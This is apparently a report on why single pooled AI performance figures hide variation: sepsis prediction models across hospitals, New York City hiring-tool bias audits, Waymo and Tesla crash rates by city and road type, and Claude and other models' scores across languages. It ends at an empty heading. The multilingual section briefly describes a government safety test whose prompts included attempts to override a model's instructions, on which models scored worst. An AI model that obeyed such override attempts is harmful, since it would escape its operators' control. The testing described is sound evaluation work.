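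The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a summary by the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation. The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients, and that the model may be most useful at hospitals with healthier patients. Nine hospitals are too few to establish the cause, and the sepsis rate alone does not explain the pattern, since Hospital H had less sepsis than Hospital E but a much lower AUC.

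### What has changed since

Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health in New York pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's predictive tools, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients.

| Epic tool | Epic's AUC | Pooled AUC from outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

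The sepsis row covers only the first version of the model, and Lyons's nine hospitals make up all but two of its 11 sites. None of the 11 reached the bottom of Epic's range. The pooled figure's 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, is for the average across sites, and five of the 11 sites fall outside it. A hospital manager could easily mistake it for the range to expect locally. The deterioration tool's pooled figure matches Epic's almost exactly, but the tool's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 among seven hospitals in a single study.

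In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. Epic released the current model, its second version, in 2022. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

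Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of a sepsis prediction model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the new version on its own records. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

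| Health system | AUC | Threshold for 60% recall | Precision | Sepsis cases left out | Recall if those count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, so a vendor cannot recommend one threshold for every hospital. The fifth column counts patients who became septic within an hour of arrival, before a blood count came back. Epic advises ignoring the model's scores in that period, and the study excluded these patients. The last column counts them as misses. MetroHealth, which has the highest AUC, then drops to third, because hospitals differ in how fast they can run a blood test.

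Emory's row pools six hospitals, so differences in prevalence may have inflated its AUC of 0.90, as they did with Zech and colleagues' X-rays. All four sites also measured the model while staff were seeing its alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have made some predictions count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the switch, which suggests any such effect was small.

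### A model that held up elsewhere

A model can still perform well outside the health system that built it. Duke University in North Carolina built Sepsis Watch using data from its own patients and has used it since 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on past records from four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Its AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, a spread of about 0.05, compared with 0.18 for Epic's first model across the nine hospitals Lyons studied.

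The preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also gives recall at each site when the threshold is set so that one alert in five is right:

| Emergency department | AUC | Recall at 20% precision | Precision at 60% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.919 | 76.2% | 23.9% |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 70.9% | 23.1% |
| Green | 0.960 | 27.0% | 16.3% |
| Wadsworth | 0.928 | 61.2% | 20.1% |

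Green has the best AUC and by far the worst recall, probably because it is a department with no hospital attached and sees fewer septic patients, which lowers precision. Raising precision there from 16.3% to 20% cuts recall by more than half. If Summa fixed recall at 60% instead of precision at 20%, the four sites would look much more alike. Reporting only AUC would hide this difference, while reporting only recall at 20% precision would exaggerate it.

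Sepsis Watch did well partly because it had an easier test than Epic's first model. All its patients came through emergency departments, the four sites belong to one health system, and the researchers, many of them from Duke, used a single definition of sepsis. They also used past records, so the study shows that the model also ranks patients well in Ohio but didn't test whether nurses there would find its alerts useful.

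### Comparing institutions fairly

Two hospitals' figures are comparable only if both counted the same thing. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. They ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model without showing staff its scores.

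| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Each precision figure uses the threshold that best balanced recall against false alarms under that definition of sepsis. The AUC varies by 0.09 depending on the definition, almost as much as it varies across Wong and colleagues' four health systems. SEP-1 gives the highest AUC, but Sepsis-3 gives the highest precision.

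The time allowed for a prediction to come true has a similar effect. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the first version in two county emergency departments in Houston, where 5,433 patients had sepsis. The model raised an alert at some point for 2,253 of them (41%), but for only 550 within the six hours before sepsis began. The researchers reported recall within six hours as 14.7%, counting the 1,703 septic patients with an alert at any other time as not having sepsis. Across all 5,433 patients with sepsis, recall was 10%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

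Case mix is harder to equalise. At Mass General Brigham, about two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and very few of them had sepsis. The model can easily rank these people below patients with sepsis, which raises the AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up 4,328 of the 5,832 Sepsis-3 cases, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. A hospital with a busy walk-in department could therefore report a higher pooled AUC than a specialist centre using the same model. The standardisation formula does not work for AUC, so it is simplest to compare hospitals on the same kind of patient, such as those admitted from the emergency department.

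Whether to adjust for case mix depends on the decision. A vendor looking for hospitals that have installed its tool badly should adjust, or it will keep investigating cancer centres because of their case mix. A cancer centre deciding whether to switch the tool on needs the unadjusted figure for its own patients.

A hospital's mix of patients can also change suddenly. The IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that daily sepsis alerts at the 24 hospitals rose by 43% in the first wave of COVID-19, while the number of patients fell by 35%. That is about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker. At Michigan, nurses found the load untenable and the hospital paused the alerts.

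Even with the same definition and case mix, hospitals will differ by chance. A funnel plot shows how much of the difference chance could explain. It puts each hospital's number of cases on the horizontal axis and its rate on the vertical one, with a line at the overall rate *p*. Around that line run two limits, which for 95% are

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of cases. The limits are wide for small hospitals and narrow for large ones, which gives the plot its shape. Suppose a tool's overall recall is 60%:

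| Sepsis cases at the hospital | Recall expected from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 25 | 41% to 79% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% |
| 2,500 | 58% to 62% |

A hospital where the tool caught 11 of 25 cases has a recall of 44%, which is within its 95% limits. One where it caught 1,425 of 2,500 has a recall of 57%, which is outside them. Investigators using a league table would go to the small hospital because it ranks at the bottom, although only the large hospital's difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 hospitals, about 10 would fall outside the 95% limits even if the tool worked equally well everywhere, so analysts often add wider limits. If they replace 1.96 with 3.09, fewer than one of the 200 hospitals would be expected to fall outside by chance.

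Of Lyons's nine hospitals, only hospital G falls within such limits. A standard approximation for AUC gives 95% limits of about ±0.013 around the average of 0.65 at G, and ±0.004 at the much larger hospital A. The other eight hospitals fall outside even G's wider limits. When nearly every hospital is an outlier, the plot no longer identifies bad sites, but shows that the hospitals don't share one underlying performance level. A single vendor figure therefore cannot describe any of the hospitals well. Patel and colleagues likewise attribute 99.7% of the variation among the 11 sepsis sites to real differences rather than chance.

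### Employers as institutions

New York City applies institution-level reporting to hiring. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Each employer must publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set the method in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The rule sets no minimum ratio, although US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.

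The audit may still use data pooled from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The rule does not require a separate figure for each employer, so even one with three years of its own data, enough for a sound audit, may publish just the pooled result if it contributes that data.

Suppose one employer selects 200 of 400 men and 80 of 400 women, an impact ratio of 0.40. The vendor's other customers together select half of their 9,600 men and half of their 9,600 women.

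| Selected | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one employer | 200 of 400 (50%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 0.40 |
| Other employers | 4,800 of 9,600 (50%) | 4,800 of 9,600 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled audit | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,880 of 10,000 (48.8%) | 0.98 |

The employer could lawfully post the 0.98 on its website. Pooling helps an employer with too few applicants for its own audit, but the rule would serve applicants better if it also required each contributor's own selection rates.

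An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still explain the omission and give the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio. In DCWP's own illustration, the lowest ratio by sex and race together is 0.789, for Native American and Alaska Native women. They are 17 of 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio. One argument for omitting it is that the ratio would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected eight of them instead of seven.

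A minimum count would guard against small numbers better than a percentage does. In a vendor's pooled file of a million applicants, an auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 19,999 people because it is below 2%, even though the group is large enough for a precise estimate. In another of DCWP's illustrations, with 168 people, the auditor must report a ratio for a group of four because it is above 2%. The calculations also leave out applicants whose sex or race is unknown, 250 of them in the first illustration, though the summary must include their number.

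DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller judged DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DCWP had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached DCWP. DCWP has agreed to most of the recommendations. Until it acts on them, a posted audit is weak evidence of compliance, and a low number of complaints is a poor measure of how many applicants have had trouble.

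### People whom every institution turns away

Even accurate employer-level reports cannot show what happens to a person who applies to several employers. Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer's tool wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the tools make independent mistakes, about three people are rejected by all five (0.2⁵ × 10,000). If all five employers use the same model in the same way, 2,000 people are rejected by all five. In both cases, the error rate is 20% in each employer's report and in the pooled data. The impact ratios could also be perfect if the 2,000 were spread evenly across the groups.

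In 2023, Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed ecosystem-level analysis for this problem. It counts how many of the available models fail each person, instead of scoring one model over many people. Evaluators can then compare the share of people whom every model fails with the share expected if the models' errors were independent. Across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, the researchers found that some people regularly got a wrong result from every model. When one model improved, it mostly helped people whom another model already classified correctly, so the share failed by every model rarely shrank. For skin disease images, the analysis revealed racial disparities in the models' results that did not appear in human judgements.

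These were not hiring records, so we can't use the results to estimate how many job applicants are rejected everywhere. Independence is also a demanding baseline, because some cases are hard for any judge, human or machine, and would produce shared errors even among tools with nothing in common.

Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models, partly on a CV-screening task. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

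Measuring how often real employers all reject the same qualified applicant would ordinarily mean linking each applicant's results across companies. A regulator could avoid that by running one set of test applications through every employer's tool and counting the qualified ones that every tool rejects.

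## Reporting by place and driving conditions

Automated driving has some of the most detailed regional figures of any deployed AI. A city is the natural reporting unit for a robotaxi fleet, as a hospital is for a sepsis model. But a city-level figure can still combine easy and hard driving, such as trips through quiet suburbs at noon and crowded nightlife districts at 2 a.m.

### One robotaxi fleet in four cities

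Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage voluntarily. In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), IIHS researchers used that mileage to compare the cars with human drivers. They started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded two with missing descriptions and 239 that were not real crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened while a human was driving.

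The other 736 crashes were still not comparable with human crashes. Companies had to report any contact, however slight, while human drivers tend to report only more serious crashes, and not all of those. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 (22%), of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

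| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

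Austin's figure is very uncertain because it depends on two crashes. The study reports 3% and IIHS's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 4%, but the difference is due to rounding.

The mix of cities has little effect on the overall 68% reduction in crashes. Human drivers would have had about 192 crashes over the same miles in each city. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer.

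The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco comes more from differences in the human crash rate than in Waymo's. Waymo's crash rate was about 40% higher in San Francisco, but the human rate there was about half the rate in Phoenix. Part of the difference in human rates may come from reporting thresholds. Arizona's threshold for a police report was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California, so the Phoenix data probably include more minor human crashes. The human data for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly within the city. If driving is easier in those areas, the 35% figure for San Francisco understates Waymo's advantage.

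### A different outcome, a different weakest city

Counting only injury crashes makes the cities look much more alike. In the same IIHS data, Waymo's injury crash rate was 82% below the human rate in Phoenix, 78% below in Los Angeles and 76% below in San Francisco. Waymo had no injury crashes in Austin, the city where it did worst when all crashes are counted.

Waymo's own safety page, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, has yet another order:

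| Waymo compared with humans | Any injury | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 77% lower | 90% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 84% lower | 94% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 77% lower | 100% lower |
| Austin | 84% lower | 90% lower | 100% lower |
| Atlanta | 87% lower | 92% lower | 100% lower |
| All five | 82% lower | 82% lower | 95% lower |

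Waymo's results for crashes with any injury are weakest in Los Angeles, though it has had no serious-injury crash there. Its results for serious injuries are weakest in Phoenix. Atlanta's 100% is weak evidence because human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance.

San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes here, mainly because Waymo compares itself with a much higher human crash rate. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.28 in the IIHS data. Waymo adjusts police counts upward to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report, but the same adjustment would raise the IIHS rate only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from geography, because Waymo uses data for the county instead of the wider urban area and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive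 most.

The pooled figure depends heavily on the San Francisco benchmark. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. San Francisco accounts for about 59% of that reduction but only 30% of the miles. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 73% instead of 82%.

A percentage reduction can also hide how often the cars crash. Waymo's injury crash rate in Atlanta is 0.81 per million miles, its second highest. Its percentage reduction there is still the second largest, because human drivers in Atlanta crash so often. In Phoenix, the reduction is smaller but Waymo's crash rate is also lower, at 0.56. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis needs both the crash rate and the percentage reduction.

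Each outcome measure also has its own bias. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo car was empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Airbags in a Waymo car deploy even when the car is empty. Waymo points out that its reductions in airbag and injury crashes are similar, which suggests that empty cars account for little of the benefit.

### Matching the streets and the hours

Waymo adjusts for place by standardising human crash rates to its own mix of driving. It weights the human rate in each small area of a city by how far Waymo drives there. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their overall rate is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving in the centre, the adjusted human rate is 4.8. A Waymo rate of 2.4 would be 14% below the unadjusted human rate and 50% below the adjusted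 one.

Because this adjustment can be so large, outside researchers need to check it. Waymo publishes the number of human crashes, human miles and Waymo miles for each small area, so they can repeat the calculation.

The figures on the safety page don't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* describes a separate study of 127 million Waymo miles that does. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates are 2 to 5 times the average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times at weekends. Those hours account for 1.5% of human miles and about 6% of Waymo's. If the overnight rate is four times the average, human drivers keeping Waymo's hours would be expected to crash about 14% more often per mile. Ignoring the time of day therefore probably understates Waymo's advantage a little.

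In that study, Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had at the same places and times, and 189 of those would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when many people on the road are tired or drunk. Teoh and colleagues explain that such a benchmark reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could. It can be used to judge whether robotaxis make a city's roads safer, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver needs a different benchmark. Waymo has found no public data for building one.

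A single national benchmark would be worse than either of Waymo's. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The national average is about three times Boston's rate and about a third of Memphis's.

Even within the category "freeway", crash risk varies widely by city. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (2025), Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues at Waymo calculated 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix.

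### How road type shrank Autopilot's advantage

In 2018, Tesla began publishing quarterly crash figures for Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) analysed the reports for July 2018 to March 2021. On average, the crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower than in Teslas driven without it but with safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

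The reports did not give the mix of roads, so Goodall took it from a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. In those cars, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with a speed limit of at least 55 miles per hour, which Goodall treated as freeways. For manual driving the share was 30%. Data from a separate study of about 3,500 American drivers showed 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them. If the freeway crash rate is 1, and Autopilot makes no difference on either kind of road, the expected rates are

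Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

manual driving: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

Road mix alone would therefore make Autopilot's rate 63% of the manual rate. In Tesla's figures, it is 57%. Dividing 57 by 63 gives about 0.9, so after adjusting for road mix, Autopilot's rate is about 10% lower than the manual rate. That is an average over 11 quarters, and in two of them Autopilot's adjusted rate was higher.

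Goodall also adjusted for age, which matters when comparing Teslas with the general public. Only 0.7% of Tesla owners in a 2018 survey were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed American drivers, and the youngest drivers crash about twice as often as average. Giving Tesla's drivers the national age mix would raise their crash rates by about 11%. This 11% adjustment should not be subtracted from the 10%, because Tesla owners are on both sides of the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving.

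The 10% figure is sensitive to the ratio of 2.01. If crashes were more than about 2.3 times as frequent off freeways as on them, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate would be higher than manual driving's. Goodall got 2.01 by counting severe and police-reportable crashes, which seemed the closest match to Tesla's definition. Airbag crashes alone were slightly less frequent off freeways, and using that ratio would make Autopilot's adjusted rate 47% lower than manual driving's, though the data included very few such crashes. The analysis supports the view that road mix could explain most of the 43% difference, but it doesn't measure Autopilot's safety precisely. It also can't correct for drivers who switch Autopilot off before a difficult lane change or exit.

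### Tesla's figures since November 2025

In November 2025, Tesla published separate highway and non-highway figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which works on highways and city streets but needs a driver to supervise. Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or similar restraint deploys. On highways, it reported one major collision per 8.9 million miles with FSD and estimated the US average at one per 1.5 million. Off highways, it reported one per 2.9 million miles with FSD and estimated the US average at one per 505,000.

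Reports that repeat Tesla's numbers can omit the split between highway and non-highway driving. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* gives the non-highway pair as if it covered all driving. Tesla's own page has also featured a pooled comparison in 2026. Electrek reports it as one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. The FSD figure comes from 830 collisions over about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

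Tesla's "US average" by road type is partly an assumption. Tesla says it divides national mileage by a federal estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car needed towing. The federal data have no comparable highway split, so Tesla splits the average using the ratio between highway and non-highway crash rates in its own manually driven cars. The two US averages are therefore not independent evidence of how much safer highways are for other drivers.

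The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2025) raises further objections in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. He notes that the average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks modern safety features. Compared with manually driven Teslas that have those features, which go about 5 million highway miles between major collisions, FSD's highway advantage falls from 5.9 times to 1.8 times. Koopman adds that some severe crashes destroy the equipment that would report them, and that people may use FSD on easier miles. He concludes that the report shows "nothing useful" about FSD's practical safety.

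In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised several of these points in a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They object that Tesla compares its own airbag crashes with a national count of crashes that required towing, a broader category, although federal airbag data exist. They also criticise Tesla for attributing a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, when NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. Tesla therefore counts a driver who takes over from FSD ten seconds before a crash as driving manually.

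The age of the cars and the towing data affect only the comparison with the US average. A comparison within Tesla's fleet avoids both problems, and Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its application for European approval, has enough detail for one. It gives miles and major collisions in North America from January to October 2025 on four types of road:

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles | FSD compared with manual |
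|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |
| All roads | | | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% lower |

The manual figures are for Teslas with active safety features. If FSD were driven on the same mix of roads as those cars, its rate would be 0.262 and its advantage 48%. Road type explains some of FSD's lead, but much less than it explained of Autopilot's lead in Goodall's analysis.

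The software accounts for only part of the remaining 48%. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, any of which could influence when a driver turns FSD on. The supervising driver also prevents some crashes, so these rates cannot show how safe FSD would be without supervision.

The dashboard also casts doubt on the older Autopilot result. Manually driven Teslas had about 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them. Goodall's method would put Autopilot's crash rate about a third above that of manual driving if it used this ratio instead of 2.01. The cars and the road categories have changed since 2021, so this tests how sensitive the method is to the ratio and is not a new estimate.

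Tesla has published a similar split for five European countries. EVWire (2026) reports that FSD had no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles there from April 10 to July 26, 2026. At the rate for manually driven Teslas in those countries, it would have had between eight and nine collisions. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but part of it could be because FSD drove easier miles.

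### Crash reports without mileage

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had 32 driverless crashes in San Francisco that the researchers judged reportable or possibly reportable, compared with Waymo's 25. Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023. Its mileage is not public, so its crash rate could have been more than double Waymo's if it drove half as far, or lower than Waymo's if it drove twice as far.

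NHTSA has warned that, without mileage, its crash counts "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another". People therefore estimate the mileage. Fortune (2026) divided 14 crashes of Tesla robotaxis in Austin by an estimated 800,000 miles to get one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for an average driver is one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate about four times as high. But the mileage estimate is extrapolated from paid miles, which may leave out trips without a passenger. If the cars had driven 1.2 million miles, their crash rate would be about 2.7 times the average driver's. The two rates may also be based on different definitions of a crash.

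The crash counts are also incomplete. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* reports that Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another after a month, when federal investigators called. In June 2025, NHTSA also raised the damage threshold for reporting minor crashes, so counts from before and after that change aren't directly comparable.

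NHTSA could close the largest gap by requiring companies to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues want it reported by month and place, with driverless miles listed separately from supervised ones. The senators also want the number of vehicles, road type and operating conditions. NHTSA is planning a rule on how to assess automated driving, and OMB's listing for the rule includes metrics to track safety outcomes. The first step, though, would only be to ask for public comment.

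Calculating a crash rate for a driving condition requires both the number of crashes and the miles driven in that condition, so a single national mileage total would not be enough. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may be worse at driving in the dark, or it may just do more of its driving then. The researchers couldn't tell which, because mileage by lighting condition wasn't available for either group.

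## Reporting by language

EU rules require the largest platforms to report moderation accuracy for each official language, but a chatbot developer can still publish one score for all languages. A pooled score weights each language by its share of uses, so when most uses are in English, the score mostly reflects performance in English.

Research on evaluation leans towards English too. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys papers in which a language model grades answers. Of 650 papers that mentioned such graders, only 33 dealt with several languages or with low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training.

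### One safety test in ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the European Union. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. The testers translated prompts, or checked machine translations, for Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They gave the prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download. Human annotators judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm.

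On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Other languages tended to score slightly below English, but none by more than about 10 to 15%. Even Japanese and Mandarin, which have plenty of digital text, were slightly behind. On privacy, English scored worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. Picking the best of several languages exaggerates this difference, but the result is still a reason not to assume that English is always safest. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 points within a category, so a low Swahili score may reflect the model more than the language.

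Similar overall rates can hide differences between languages. The models gave unacceptable answers about as often in Cantonese as in English, but not always to the same prompts. The answer was unacceptable only in Cantonese about as often as it was unacceptable only in English, so these differences cancelled out in the overall rates.

The prompts also varied by language. The Cantonese and Farsi tests left out attempts to override instructions, the category where models did worst, especially outside English. Their overall scores are therefore not comparable with the Japanese score, which included that category. Both models date from 2024 and most results come from a single run, so the exercise is a better guide to testing methods than to current systems.

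### A knowledge gap that has narrowed

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives Claude models' scores on translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as percentages of each model's English score. An older version covers the same 14 languages besides English, so readers can see how the gap with English has changed. Haiku is the smaller, cheaper model in both versions.

| Score as a share of English | Claude Opus 4 (older) | Claude Fable 5.2 (newer) | Claude Haiku 3.5 (older) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (newer) |
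|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0% | 99.8% | 94.6% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 96.7% | 99.4% | 80.1% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 99.2% | 72.9% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 99.2% | 64.7% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 98.5% | 46.1% | 87.0% |

The strongest models' shortfall in Yoruba, a West African language, fell from 21.1% to 1.5%. The two figures come from different translations of the exam, so small changes mean little, but translation is unlikely to explain a drop this large. The cheaper model still has a much larger shortfall, so a company's report should name the exact model its chatbot uses.

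Scores relative to English also make error rates look closer than they are. If Haiku 5.5 got 90% of the English questions right, it would get 78.3% right in Yoruba, so its error rate would more than double, from 10% to 21.7%. And because the exam is multiple choice, a high score doesn't show that the model writes good Yoruba or declines harmful requests in it.

### Averages by traffic and by language

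A report that needs a single figure can weight each language by its share of uses or count every language equally. Suppose English accounts for 80% of uses, Yoruba accounts for 0.1%, and the other 13 languages in Anthropic's tables split the rest evenly.

| Score as a share of English | Weighted by traffic | Each language equal | Yoruba alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97.4% | 85.5% | 46.1% |
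| Claude Opus 4 | 99.3% | 95.4% | 78.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99.4% | 96.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.5% |

A manager who wants to predict the total number of failures needs the traffic-weighted average, which describes a typical use. But it puts Haiku 3.5 within 3% of its English score, even though the model scored less than half as well in Yoruba. The equal-weighted average describes a typical language on the list, which makes neglected languages easier to notice.

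An average weighted by traffic can rise because a model serves some users badly. If Yoruba speakers give up on a chatbot or switch to English, Yoruba's weight shrinks and the average rises, although the model is no better. An equally weighted average depends instead on which languages are included. Adding ten languages on which Haiku 5.5 scores as well as it does on Spanish would raise its average from 96.5% to 97.2%.

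An average across languages does not identify the weakest one, but a reader can calculate the highest failure rate it could have. A language's failure rate cannot exceed the pooled failure rate divided by that language's share of the test prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 pools its safety results for harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chatbot, 94.67% of responses did not facilitate harm. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts, one of them could have a failure rate as high as 37% (7 × 5.33%). With the added instructions, the pooled safety rate was 99.53%, which lowers that maximum to 3.3%.

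The same card gives an average accuracy of 94.0% on the translated exam over 42 languages. That average doesn't rule out a score of 0% in one language, because an average loss of 6 points adds up to 252 points over 42 languages, and a single language can account for at most 100 of them. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* avoids this problem by giving a score for each of 16 languages alongside the average, which is 93.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

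### When the grader is weaker in one language

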